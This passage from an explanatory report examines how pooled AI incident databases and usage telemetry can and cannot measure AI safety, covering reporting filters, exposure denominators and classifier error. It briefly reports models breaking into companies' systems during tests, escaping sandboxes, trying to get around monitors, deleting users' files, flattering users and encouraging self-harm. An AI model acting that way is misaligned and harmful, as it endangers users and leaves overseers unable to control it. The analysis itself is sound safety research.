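# Can pooled AI incident reports and usage data support safety evaluation?

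## What pooled incident data are and what they are asked to show

Pooled AI incident data are incident reports from many AI products, model versions and settings, combined into one dataset and analysed together. An incident report is a record of a harm or near-harm that involved an AI system. The equivalent in medicine is the case report, and drug regulators have collected case reports on medicines for decades. The AI collections are much newer. McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, dates the start of his AI Incident Database (AIID) to late 2018. He modelled it on aviation, which owes much of its safety record to the systematic study of accidents. Companies, regulators and journalists now want to use such data to learn whether AI products are safe, and whether new versions are safer than old ones.

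### Three kinds of data

The best-known collections draw on the news. The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment that implicates an AI system. Contributors submit sources, mostly news articles, and editors group those about the same event under one incident number. Each entry has a title, a date, a description of about 500 characters, and fields for the alleged developer, the alleged deployer (whoever put the system to use), the harmed parties and the systems involved. The systems field might list both "ChatGPT" and a broader class such as "chatbots". The guide lists no field for the exact model version, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions, which precede the user's own), the safeguards in force or the amount of use.

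The second large news-based collection belongs to the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a commercial news platform clusters articles about the same event, and language models then sort the clusters and write the title, the summary and the entries for country, severity and affected groups. The monitor classes an event as an "incident" if it led to harm and as a "hazard" if it could plausibly have done so. When Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, compared the two collections, the AIID held 1,460 incidents and the OECD's monitor 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. The OECD's monitor holds many more duplicates, and many more stories about a general pattern with no single event behind them, so its larger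 count does not mean that it found six times as much harm. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025) identifies such differences in structure and detail as an obstacle to combining databases.

Reports to an authority are different because someone is required to file them. The clearest example is in California, where every company that tests autonomous vehicles on public roads must report a collision within ten days and the miles its vehicles drove each year (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*). The state therefore has records of both harm and use, which is rare. Nothing similar exists for chatbots and most other AI products, and the reporting laws now coming into force cover only the most serious cases.

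Usage telemetry consists of the logs a developer keeps of how people use its product: sessions, prompts, outputs, automatic flags and tool actions, such as an AI agent editing a file or making a purchase. Telemetry can supply much of what the public record lacks, since a developer can log which version answered, under which system prompt, and how often. It covers only what happens inside the product, so it can show what a chatbot wrote to a distressed user but not what the user did afterward. Outsiders also see very little of it. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that about 0.15% of the users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, a figure that Mengesha and colleagues rely on heavily. Such disclosures are selective, and OpenAI gave some of the accompanying results only as graphs or relative percentages.

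The missing fields matter all the more because a product's behaviour can change while its name stays the same. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes two examples. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model excessively flattering. In May, somebody changed the system prompt of xAI's chatbot, Grok, and it began to bring up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. An analyst who pools all reports filed under "Grok" therefore combines at least two systems that behaved quite differently. Missing information is an even bigger problem with agents. Ezell and colleagues point out that public records usually leave out an agent's chain of thought (the written reasoning it produces before acting) and its browser history, and the fault may lie in the scaffolding, the code that passes material between the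 model and its tools.

### What a protocol fixes in advance

A protocol is a plan that investigators fix before collecting data. It defines what a case is and specifies how they will look for cases, count use, and make comparisons.

The clinical trial is the standard example. Suppose a company wants to know whether a new drug causes a rash. Before enrolling patients, the investigators write down who may take part, what counts as a rash, when staff will examine every patient's skin, and how they will compare the two groups. They assign patients at random to the drug or the comparison treatment. If staff do not know who received which treatment, they look equally hard for rashes in both groups. The investigators know how many patients are in each group because they enrolled them. If the drug group then has more rashes than chance would explain, few explanations remain other than the drug.

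Pooled incident data have almost none of this. Some harms are recorded because a family sued or a screenshot spread on social media, and others are never recorded. Nobody randomly assigned users to versions, and usually nobody outside the company knows how many users there were.

The collections do have rules, and the AIID's guide is long and careful. CSET's *AI Incident Collection*, an explainer from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, sets out what a planned collection should settle, starting with why to collect and then who, what, when, where and how. But the rules of a news-based database cover only what happens to a source once it arrives, not who was looking for harm or how hard they looked. The rules also change while the data accumulate. The OECD replaced its older machine-learning classifier with language models in November 2024 and has been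 re-annotating earlier entries since. Atherton and McGregor warn that merging two AIID entries for the same company can change that company's count without any new event. Some of the uncertainty would remain under any set of rules; Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2025) reviewed more than 750 incidents in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* and judged it unavoidable.

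### Five questions under one name

"Safety evaluation" can mean at least five things, and they need very different evidence. Take chatbots and self-harm.

One well-documented case is enough to show that a harm can happen, such as a chatbot encouraging a user to end their life, and missing information about other users doesn't weaken that conclusion. The case does have to be verified, though, because the AIID records allegations without adjudicating them. A search that finds no cases is much weaker evidence that a harm can't happen, because harms can go unreported.

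*How often does it happen?* This is the hazard rate, the true number of harmful events per unit of exposure. Estimating it requires the exposure, or denominator, which is the number of opportunities for the harm to occur, such as sessions, users, agent actions or miles. The choice of unit can change the answer. If people start having longer conversations, the rate per conversation can rise while the rate per message stays flat.

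Determining whether version B is safer than version A requires two hazard rates and a fair comparison between them. If a developer gave version B to business customers first, while teenagers with free accounts stayed on version A, fewer self-harm cases would turn up under B even if the two models were identical. The type of user would then be a confounder, a factor that affects both which version people use and how likely harm is. One remedy is to compare the versions within a stratum, a subgroup such as one type of user or task.

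*Did the model cause the harm?* This depends on whether a particular death would have happened without the conversation. AIID editors apply a rough version of this test when they decide whether to admit an event, but Atherton and McGregor caution that "implicated" does not mean solely responsible and does not prove a technical defect. A developer with logs can go a little further by replay, running logged inputs again on one or more model versions to compare their outputs. Replay may show that another version would have answered differently, but the developer would still have to judge what the user would have done then.

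Using incident data to predict what a system's next version will do requires some reason to think that the past carries over, because all such data concern systems already in use. The version of GPT-4o that flattered users is a discouraging precedent. According to OpenAI, changes that had each looked beneficial on their own may have combined to cause the fault. Ezell and colleagues add that the cause was not obvious even to OpenAI.

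It is easy to mistake an answer to one of these questions for an answer to another. Abraham and colleagues report that a post on the AIID's blog called deepfake-enabled fraud "a default business model". Four days later, the *Guardian* ran a headline about fraud "on an industrial scale" and attributed the claim to a "study". The records behind the post left little doubt that such fraud happens, but they could not show how often it happens per person exposed or per call received.

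### Exposure, hazard and reporting

Between the harm and the database stands a third quantity, the reporting probability: the chance that an event which happened is detected, recorded and enters the dataset. Put together, the three give

**expected reports = exposure × hazard rate × reporting probability.**

Mengesha et al. and Abraham et al. break raw counts down into these factors. To see the difficulty, suppose a medical chatbot has 2 million sessions in a year and recommends a dangerous dose 100 times per million sessions, which makes 200 dangerous recommendations. If one in ten of these reaches a public database, the database should gain about 20 reports that year. The next year it gains 40.

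| What changed | Sessions | Dangerous recommendations per million sessions | Reporting probability | Expected reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 2 million | 100 | 10% | 20 |
| Use doubled | 4 million | 100 | 10% | 40 |
| The chatbot became twice as dangerous | 2 million | 200 | 10% | 40 |
| Reporting doubled | 2 million | 100 | 20% | 40 |
| Use quadrupled and the chatbot became twice as safe | 8 million | 50 | 10% | 40 |

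Someone who sees only the 40 reports cannot tell these histories apart. In the last row, the reports double even though each session becomes safer.

The word "expected" is needed because actual counts vary by chance. If the cases arise independently, an expected 20 will commonly turn out as anything from 12 to 29. With more data, this variation shrinks relative to the total. But the histories in the table would be just as hard to tell apart with 40,000 reports as with 40, because one observed count cannot determine three unknown factors. Statisticians call this a question of identification, meaning whether the data and the stated assumptions together determine the quantity sought, however large the dataset.

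Exposure figures let analysts calculate a report rate, but they can't get the hazard rate from it without knowing the reporting probability, because the report rate is the product of the two. For example, 20 reports over 2 million sessions is a rate of 10 reports per million sessions. The hazard rate is 10 events per million sessions if every event led to a report, but 1,000 if one in a hundred did. Analysts who lack exposure figures sometimes use disproportionality analysis, which tests whether one kind of harm makes up a larger share of a product's reports than of other products' reports.

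Pooling can change the reporting probability even when nobody's reporting habits change. Suppose hospital staff report half of dangerous recommendations and people at home report one in fifty. If home use grows faster than hospital use, the reporting probability for the pooled data falls. The formula also assumes that each event produces at most one record. If one event can produce several, as when the OECD's monitor registers late articles as a separate event, the last factor is the average number of records per event rather than a probability.

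### Two views of what the counts can bear

Abraham and colleagues argue that incident databases cannot measure risk, meaning likelihood and severity together, without further data on how widely the systems are used and how often people report incidents. They tested this on autonomous vehicles, where California's compulsory reports provide something close to the true number of collisions. The AIID's monthly incident counts correlated only weakly with the state's monthly collision counts (0.12, where 1 is a perfect correlation and 0 is none). Some of the mismatch may arise because the AIID series seems to have included Tesla driver-assistance crashes and a few events outside California. Even so, the correlation is low for a field that the press follows closely. Abraham and colleagues still think that a panel of experts who know where and how companies deploy a technology can read the reports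 and judge whether a type of harm is rare, spreading or established.

Mengesha and colleagues are more hopeful about trends. They accept that no raw count measures risk, but argue that an analyst can estimate harm and exposure separately for two periods, state how much confidence the sources justify, and give no answer when they justify too little. Comparing periods helps because the reporting probability, whatever its level, cancels out if it is the same in both. For chatbots and self-harm, they concluded with medium confidence that harm per relevant conversation fell between 2024 and 2025 while the number of such conversations rose. The incident databases contributed only a lower bound to that result. The estimates came from OpenAI's published percentages and from figures on web traffic and users.

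The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) makes a more modest claim about how the share of media coverage shifts among 14 themes. Because this claim is about coverage, it doesn't need a denominator.

The two papers have three authors in common, but they differ in how much they rely on the assumption that reporting stays steady or changes measurably. That assumption is hard to meet for AI in the 2020s. Atherton told Time that the rise in recorded incidents partly reflects closer media scrutiny of the technology.

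## How an event becomes a record

The reporting probability in the formula is the product of several probabilities. Suppose a medical chatbot recommends a dangerous dose and a patient takes it. Somebody has to notice that the patient is ill, connect the illness with the chatbot, write the event down and make it public. The people who run a database then have to find the account and decide that it belongs in their collection. These steps act as six filters: detection, attribution, recording, disclosure, capture and scope. If 70% of the cases that reach each filter pass it, about 12% of all cases enter the database. A change in the pass rate at any one filter changes that figure in proportion.

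### What each filter loses

Some harms go undetected because nobody is looking for them. A user who follows slightly wrong tax advice may never find out, and a teenager who gradually becomes dependent on a companion chatbot has no single moment to report. Mengesha and colleagues list chronic and diffuse harms among those that news-based databases under-represent. Dramatic events can also go unnoticed. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. Michigan Public's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026) reports that the attacks at first went unnoticed. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic Investigate Tens Of Thousands Of AI Incidents* reports that Anthropic found three such cases only in a review prompted by OpenAI's incident. Logs help only once somebody reads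 them, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September that his company was still trying to make sense of "petabytes of agent activity logs".

People may also notice a harm without knowing that an AI system was involved. Someone tricked by a cloned voice into wiring money may report an ordinary fraud, and a job applicant screened out by a ranking system may assume that other applicants were stronger. The AI system's role can remain unclear even after an event becomes public. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 487 publicly disclosed failures and vulnerabilities of AI agents. It marked 113 of them as debatable because it was unclear whether the agent itself had acted, or had only been attacked or given advice that a person followed.

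Some harms go unrecorded because the people who notice them don't report them, and the records that do exist lack most of the detail. A lawyer who catches a chatbot inventing a citation may close the window without telling anyone. For 390 of the 487 records in the registry, the sources contain no information on how any safeguard performed, and Kumar and colleagues could not establish for any of them what access the agent's tools had. Safeguards that worked leave even less evidence, because people seldom file a report when nothing happened.

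Whoever holds a record may also keep it private. In late September 2026, Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Scoop* that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were examining tens of thousands of incidents in which models took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic, such as escaping a sandbox (a sealed test environment) or trying to get around monitors. Many of the incidents were not yet public. The sources were anonymous, and the total combines successful and failed attempts, from both real-world use and tests in which staff were trying to make the models misbehave. Most of the incidents are not known to have caused any harm, so the total is not a count of harms.

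It can't serve as a rate either. The companies conduct hundreds of thousands of test runs or more, according to the same sources, so even a rare behaviour would produce a large total. Mills gives the example of Anthropic's Opus 5.5, which tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5% of runs in an experiment where the task had no other solution. A million runs like those would produce 15,000 attempts. If the sources are right, though, the public sees only a small part of what the companies have on file, and the companies largely choose which part. Mengesha and colleagues point out that the EU's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents to authorities but doesn't require the authorities to share those reports with the public.

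Which events get recorded depends on where a database's staff look. Kumar and colleagues searched in English, which may have cost them events in other languages. They used 17 kinds of source, but a single security research website supplied 75 of the 336 records in their main analysis, which covers generative systems in which the agent acted. All 75 described demonstrated weaknesses with no actual victim. Excluding that website raises the share of records involving actual harm from 24% to 31%, so more posts from it would have made agents look safer by this measure.

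Finally, databases define incidents in ways that deliberately exclude some events. The registry leaves out deepfakes, audits of biased output and classifiers that determine eligibility, so it can't support claims about automated discrimination. METR tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and its catalogue, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, is much narrower. It includes only cases in which an agent took steps clearly against its user's intention, and it held 44 cases in June 2026.

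Kumar and colleagues are unusually explicit that, because of such filters, no count in their registry estimates how often agents fail, how common failures are, which vendor is riskier or whether a safeguard works. For example, 38% of their records involved actual harm, but that share mostly reflects how much researchers published. Harm occurred in 179 of the 202 records of attacks in the wild and failures without an attacker, but in only 5 of the 285 records of vulnerability disclosures and research demonstrations.

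The same mixture can create a false link between autonomy and harm. In the main analysis, 8% of the records on simple assistants involve harm, against 54% of those on fully autonomous agents. Most of this gap came from the way the events became public. Vulnerability disclosures and demonstrations produced 76 of the 83 records on assistants, but only 26 of the 59 on autonomous agents. Among the remaining records, harm occurred in 6 of 7 for assistants and 30 of 33 for autonomous agents, though seven records are too few to show that autonomy makes no difference.

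### How much medicine loses

In medicine, *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed studies that compared the number of side effects reported voluntarily with the number found by intensive monitoring. The median under-reporting rate was 94%, so a typical system received about six reports for every hundred reactions.

Multiplying every count by 17 would work only if every kind of harm had the same chance of producing a report, and the chances vary widely. Barrow, Waller and Wise (2006), in *Comparison of hospital episodes with 'drug-induced' disorders*, matched UK hospital records from 1996–2000 with reports to the Yellow Card scheme, Britain's voluntary reporting system. For 20 types of reaction, the number of reports ranged from 0% to 130% of the number of hospital episodes. For reactions that ended in death, the range was 7% to 168%. A figure above 100%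 means that the two sources can't have recorded the same events one for one. Hospital staff may have coded some of the reported cases under another diagnosis, or several people may have reported the same case.

Severity does not guarantee a report either. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* describes a Canadian study of 674 episodes of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening reaction in which the skin detaches. Only 4% reached the national monitoring programme. At one Australian centre, 71.6% of 81 patients with severe skin reactions to drugs had a report on file. An analyst who used the Canadian rate to estimate total cases from the Australian reports would overestimate them about eighteenfold.

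For chatbots and most other AI products, nobody has done the intensive monitoring that such a comparison needs. California's autonomous vehicles are the main exception. Without that monitoring, analysts can't look up the reporting probability, but they can still put bounds on it.

### The test against California's collision reports

Abraham and colleagues found a weak correlation (0.123) between the AIID's monthly counts and California's. Late reporting explains little of that weakness. When they shifted one series by up to six months in either direction, the highest correlation was 0.199, at a lag of two months, and none of the correlations was statistically significant.

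For each source, they also sorted every month into one of six phases, such as "rapid expansion" or "endemic and mitigated", based on that month's count and whether counts were rising. The two sources' phases agreed in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. That gives a Cohen's kappa of 0.062, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

The phase result is weaker evidence than it looks. One phase, "no evidenced occurrence", covers months without any incident. The AIID has 46 such months out of 85, or 54%, and California has none, because testing there produced at least one collision every month. Those 46 months count as disagreements however well the AIID tracks the others, so agreement couldn't exceed 46% and kappa couldn't exceed 0.40. The observed agreement of 15.3% is 13 matches out of a possible 39, where chance would give about 8.

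The true upper limit is probably lower. The AIID averages less than one vehicle incident a month, so any month with an incident counts as above average, and under the rules no AIID month falls into either of the two "rare" phases.

Small monthly counts also limit the correlation. Suppose California has an average of nine collisions a month, with a standard deviation of five, and journalists report each one with a 7% probability, whatever the month. Even with this unbiased sample, the monthly press counts would correlate with the state's at only about 0.4, because chance causes most of the variation in a series that moves between 0 and 4. The observed correlation of 0.123 is lower, but with 85 months of data its margin of error runs from roughly −0.1 to 0.3.

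The two sources also cover different kinds of events, and Tesla's driver-assistance crashes are only part of the difference. The AIID's 75 vehicle incidents include an allegation that Tesla misrepresented its driver-assistance software and a case involving the navigation app Waze during a wildfire, neither of which is a self-driving car collision.

Abraham and colleagues also give inconsistent dates for the overlap. They describe it as January 2019 to February 2025, or 85 months, but those dates span 74 months. Their percentages are correct only for 85 months, so they presumably used that figure, and the stated start date is probably wrong. This affects the ceiling because they report a collision in every month only from January 2019 onward, and elsewhere they give the state's monthly range as 0 to 22.

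The AIID's monthly counts are a poor guide to collisions in California. The clearest evidence comes from a single event. In October 2023 the robotaxi company Cruise suspended operations after one of its cars struck and dragged a pedestrian. Cruise's collisions in the state's records fell from between six and eight a month to almost none. The AIID's counts were slightly higher in the six months after the suspension than in the six months before, which Abraham and colleagues attribute to a burst of press coverage. The rise wasn't statistically significant, but the counts didn't show that a major source of collisions had disappeared.

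Abraham and colleagues argue that expert readers can find what the statistics miss. From the individual AIID reports, they identified Waymo's first incident in California, Cruise's expansion and Cruise's exit. But they had already analysed the state's data, so the test was not blind. A better test would use a panel that had never seen the collision reports.

### Automatic flags

A developer with telemetry can avoid several of these filters by running an automatic classifier over every transcript, rather than waiting for a victim to complain or a journalist to call. But the classifier also makes errors, and when the harm is rare, false positives can far outnumber the real cases.

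Suppose a developer has 10 million transcripts, and in 100 of them the chatbot encourages self-harm. A classifier catches 90% of the real cases (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless transcripts (its false-positive rate). It therefore flags 90 real cases and about 10,000 harmless transcripts, so fewer than one flag in a hundred is correct. The developer then releases a new version of the chatbot that talks about distress in a slightly different style, and the false-positive rate rises to 0.12%.

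| | Real cases | False-positive rate | True flags | False flags | Total flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 100 | 0.10% | 90 | 10,000 | 10,090 |
| New version, equally dangerous | 100 | 0.12% | 90 | 12,000 | 12,090 |
| New version, twice as dangerous | 200 | 0.10% | 180 | 10,000 | 10,180 |

The harmless change in style raises the number of flags by about 20%, while a doubling of the real danger raises it by less than 1%. Anyone monitoring the total would therefore raise an alarm about the version with the style change instead of the more dangerous one.

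Epidemiologists have a standard remedy for imperfect tests, the Rogan-Gladen correction:

**true rate = (flag rate − false-positive rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false-positive rate).**

For the old version, the flag rate is 0.100899%. Subtracting 0.1% and dividing by 0.899 gives 0.001%, or the correct 100 cases in 10 million. The formula works here because the example supplies the exact false-positive rate. If the developer measured the false-positive rate on the old version and applied it to the new one, the formula would return about 2,300 cases instead of 100. Applying the new version's 0.12% to the old one would give about minus 2,100.

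To get the number of cases right to within 50, the developer would need to know the false-positive rate to within 0.00045 percentage points. Estimating it that precisely, with 95% confidence, would take about 190 million harmless transcripts that people had checked by hand, many times more than the developer has. Even knowing the error rates exactly wouldn't be enough here, because the number of false flags typically varies by about 100 from chance alone, which is as large as the number of real cases.

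The correction works much better for common behaviours. If 5% of transcripts contained the behaviour, an error of 0.02 percentage points in the false-positive rate would shift the estimate by only about 0.02 points. The correction fails at any frequency when the sensitivity is close to the false-positive rate, because the classifier then flags transcripts with the behaviour barely more often than those without it, and the formula divides by a number near zero. It also fails when the developer measures the error rates on one kind of transcript and applies them to another. A classifier tested on English transcripts from adults may do much worse on teenagers' slang.

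For rare harms, it is better for the developer to have people read the flagged transcripts. Ten thousand is a manageable number, and careful readers would find most of the 90 real cases among them. The ten cases that the classifier missed are harder to find because they are among nearly 10 million unflagged transcripts. The developer can estimate their number by testing the classifier on known cases, but the known cases may be the kind that are easy to spot.

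### Duplicates, composite stories and changing definitions

An event that passes every filter can still enter the data more than once. Kumar and colleagues merged 115 duplicates among 602 candidate records, leaving 487. Without merging, their total would have been 24% higher. Famous events attract the most duplicates. Abraham and colleagues analysed 75 vehicle incidents drawn from 565 press reports, and counting articles instead of events would mostly measure publicity. Merging duplicates doesn't reveal how many events are missing. The registry's sources overlap and weren't chosen at random, so the number of events that several sources share is a poor basis for estimating how many they all missed.

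Pooling several databases doesn't necessarily add much independent information. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combined incidents involving children from three collections and excluded duplicates. Of the remaining 1,331 incidents, 1,143 came from the OECD's monitor, 141 from the AIAAIC repository and 47 from the AIID. Because 86% of the records came from the OECD's monitor, the pooled figures mostly reflect how it selects incidents using a news platform and language models.

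Composite stories cause the opposite problem, because one record can stand for thousands of events. For their study of chatbots and self-harm, Mengesha and colleagues used a language model to find matching AIID entries and estimate how many harmful conversations each one described. This produced two entries and an estimate of two harmful conversations for 2024, and 12 entries and an estimate of 10,014 to 110,025 for 2025. Of the 12 entries, six concerned individual people, three described safety tests, and three were composites, including one based on a statement by OpenAI about the number of its users at risk. The composites presumably supplied nearly all of the 2025 total. Entries grew sixfold between the two years and estimated harmful conversations grew at least five-thousandfold, but neither ratio describes what happened to users. Kumar and colleagues' registry understates harm instead,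 because an entire attack campaign gets one record however many victims it had.

Even a fixed definition leaves room for judgment. Two members of Jiao's team independently coded the incidents. On a sample of 150, their agreement by Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa, was 0.73 for the type of harm and 0.67 for the type of failure. Firm conclusions usually require values above 0.80, so the team treated its findings about failures as provisional.

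Definitions also change while the data come in. According to Mother Jones' *Rest assured* (2026), OpenAI announced on 16 September 2026 that it would now investigate and report misalignment, meaning actions by its systems that go against human intentions. We should expect more reports from OpenAI after that date even if its models behaved exactly as before. An analyst who still has the older records can recount them under the new definition, so that both periods are counted the same way, but the recount will miss events that a company had no reason to write down at the time.

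## What to divide by: measuring use

For most AI products there are several sensible ways to count exposure, and companies publish few of the figures.

### How the unit changes the rate

Suppose a company replaces its coding agent with a newer version, and each version handles a million sessions. The older agent takes 10 actions and three minutes per session, while the newer one takes 40 actions and six minutes. Over those sessions, the older agent deletes 200 files that users wanted to keep, and the newer one deletes 400.

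| Deletions | Older agent | Newer agent | Safer by this measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per million sessions | 200 | 400 | Older |
| Per thousand hours of autonomous work | 4 | 4 | Neither |
| Per million actions | 20 | 10 | Newer |

All of these rates are correct. A user who starts a session is about twice as likely to lose a file with the newer agent, while an engineer comparing individual steps will find that they have become more reliable. A manager who pays for finished work may prefer to measure deletions per completed task. If the older agent completed 300,000 tasks and the newer one 900,000, that rate fell from 667 to 444 per million.

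Rates per action need particular care because the agent determines how many actions it takes. If the newer agent reads every file three times before editing it, it adds millions of harmless actions and lowers its rate, even if it deletes just as many files. A change in logging can also lower the rate, for example if one version logs ten edits as one action and the next logs them separately. For file deletions, a better denominator would be the number of commands that could delete something. But that rate would still miss the harm from unnecessary commands, since an agent that runs twice as many of them as it needs will delete more files at the same rate.

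Real figures also change depending on whether they count users or messages. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports signs of suicidal planning or intent in 0.15% of weekly users, and heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT in the same share. The shares of messages differ, at 0.05% for suicidal thoughts or intent and 0.03% for attachment. Part of that gap may come from definitions, because the message figure for suicide includes implicit signs and the user figure doesn't.

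In hospitals, the choice of unit affects both the incident rate and who appears responsible. *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* (Santoro, 2026) describes three possible units: AI outputs, clinicians' decisions in response to AI recommendations, and patient encounters in which an AI system is active. One hospital stay can trigger hundreds of outputs, most of which nobody sees, so the same harms could produce a rate per output hundreds of times lower than the rate per encounter. Counting decisions would tie the rate to the moments when AI affects care, but most electronic health records don't flag those moments. Hiring has a similar gap. Santoro notes that about 99% of Fortune 500 companies use software to track applicants, but nobody knows how many hiring decisions AI shapes.

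### The estimate for chatbots and self-harm

Mengesha and colleagues choose the unit by writing a precise question before looking for numbers. For self-harm, they take conversations in which a US user seeks support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and ask in how many the AI system encourages the user or fails to discourage them.

They also sort the evidence for each estimate into four tiers. Tier 1 is direct measurement, such as compulsory crash filings. In Tier 2, the analyst combines partial sources, and in Tier 3, experts suggest a plausible range. Tier 4 means giving no estimate, and it applies when the experts can't agree or their range covers more than a factor of 100. The result gets the confidence level of whichever estimate is less certain, harm or exposure.

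There is no public count of the relevant conversations, so the team combined partial sources. ChatGPT had about 140 million weekly users in January 2024, 300 million in January 2025 and 850 million in December 2025. Roughly 18% of them were in the United States, and ChatGPT's share of web traffic to the main generative AI platforms was between 60% and 75%. The team scaled up the US figures to cover the other platforms, which gave about 34 million US weekly users at the start of 2024 and 243 million at the end of 2025. They then assumed that 0.15% of these users had one relevant conversation each week, or about 51,000 conversations a week at the start and 365,000 at the end.

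To estimate harm, they assumed that chatbots responded badly in 60% of these conversations until July 2025, in 20% during August and September, and in 8% from October.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2025 ÷ 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations | 4 million | 12 million | 3 |
| Conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 |
| Harmful responses per conversation | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.56 |

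Mengesha and colleagues print the last calculation as 3/1.7 = 0.55 instead of 1.7/3, but their answer is right apart from rounding. They classify the trend as "mitigating", their term for rising exposure with falling harm per unit of exposure. This label can apply even when there are 1.6 million more harmful conversations a year.

They then simulated how errors in the estimates might change the label. They gave each harm estimate an uncertainty factor of 2, meaning a 95% chance that the true value lies between half and twice the estimate. Each exposure estimate had a factor of 1.5. "Mitigating" received 58.6% of the weight, "unclassifiable" 31.6%, and "escalating", the label for a rise in both exposure and harm per conversation, 9.8%.

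The uncertainty factors are rough guesses, and they are wide compared with the change the team wants to detect. Together they imply a 95% range for harm per conversation from a fall of about 80% to a rise of about 70%. The simulation also treats errors in harm and exposure as independent, although the team calculated harm from exposure. If the true share of users were 0.30% instead of 0.15%, both estimates would double and harm per conversation would stay the same.

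### Where the fall comes from

The fall from 0.60 to 0.33 is an input to the calculation, not a finding from usage data. The 0.60 for 2024 is the assumed 60%. The 0.33 for 2025 is an average of 60%, 20% and 8%, weighted by the number of conversations in each part of the year. With steady growth in users, roughly 45% of the year's conversations came before August, 20% in August and September, and 35% afterward, which gives 0.34. If the number of users had not grown in 2025, the average would have been 0.40, so the rate would still have fallen by a third.

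The estimate therefore depends on the assumed response scores, and two of the three are easy to check. Using automated grading on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, OpenAI found that 91% of the updated GPT-5's responses met its standards, compared with 77% for the previous version. These figures are close to the 92% and 80% that Mengesha and colleagues used. The dates also fit, since OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says the update was made on 3 October.

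The 60% failure rate for earlier models is harder to trace. The text of OpenAI's post compares GPT-4o with the updated GPT-5 only in relative terms. Clinicians who rated 630 responses found 52% fewer undesired answers from the newer model. By that measure GPT-4o failed about twice as often, whereas rates of 60% and 8% would mean it failed more than seven times as often. Applying the clinicians' ratio to the updated model's 9% failure rate gives about 19% for GPT-4o. Harm per conversation would then have fallen only from 0.19 in 2024 to 0.16 in 2025. This alternative isn't a better estimate, because it mixes clinicians' ratings with automated scores, but it shows how much the estimated decline depends on the 60% figure.

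The scores also come from conversations that OpenAI selected because they were likely to produce bad responses, and it warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. Its standard is stricter than the one in the monitoring question, since a response can discourage self-harm and still fall short of full compliance. The totals of 2.4 million and 4 million harmful conversations are therefore probably far too high.

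The direction of the trend is better supported, at least in late 2025. OpenAI estimates that its improvements reduced non-compliant responses about self-harm and suicide in real traffic by 65%, compared with the GPT-5 version of 15 August. The test scores imply a similar fall of 61%, from 23% to 9%. For those two versions, the difficult tests seem to have tracked ordinary use reasonably well. The post gives no comparable real-traffic figure for GPT-4o, on which most of the estimated fall between the two years depends.

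Finally, the calculation applies OpenAI's scores to every other company. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, which grew as OpenAI's share of users declined. Character.AI, whose chatbots play personas and are popular with teenagers, had 28 million monthly users in 2024 and 45 million in 2025, but OpenAI's tests did not cover those chatbots. If the other platforms had a third of the conversations in 2025 and stayed at 60%, the combined rate would have been about 0.43 instead of 0.33. The evidence supports the narrower claim that by late 2025, ChatGPT's default model handled difficult conversations about self-harm better than it had in August.

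Mengesha and colleagues' estimate for autonomous vehicles is more reliable because it starts from real counts of harm. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, recorded 537 relevant crashes in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. The mileage is less certain, but they estimate about 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025. By these figures, the rate fell from 9.4 to about 5.5 crashes per million miles.

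The 2025 figure comes from scaling up the miles of one company, Waymo, using the average of its share of industry miles (49%) and its share of crash reports (68%). A company's share of crashes is a poor guide to its share of miles, but the mistake matters little here because the 2025 rate would be below the 2024 rate with either share alone, at about 4.4 with 49% and about 7.5 with 68%.

### The missing miles in the Autosteer claim

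An earlier claim by NHTSA about Tesla cars failed the same kind of check. In June 2016 the agency opened an investigation into Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, after a fatal crash in Florida. When it closed the investigation in January 2017, NHTSA (2017) announced that the crash rate had dropped by almost 40% after Tesla installed Autosteer, the part of Autopilot that steers within a lane. News outlets and Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, repeated the figure the same day.

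NHTSA published neither the crash counts nor the mileage. Both appear in Quality Control Systems Corp.'s re-analysis, *NHTSA’s Implausible Safety Claim for Tesla’s Autosteer Driver Assistance System* (2019). The firm had to sue for the data and waited 641 days for them. Airbags deployed 86 times in 64.8 million miles before Autosteer was installed and 192 times in 235.9 million miles afterward. The rate fell 39%, from 1.33 to 0.81 deployments per million miles.

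The trouble was in the mileage. For most of the 43,781 cars, nobody had an odometer reading from the moment of installation.

| Odometer data | Cars | Deployments before | Miles counted before | Deployments after | Miles counted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact reading at installation | 5,714 | 32 | 42.0 million | 64 | 52.8 million |
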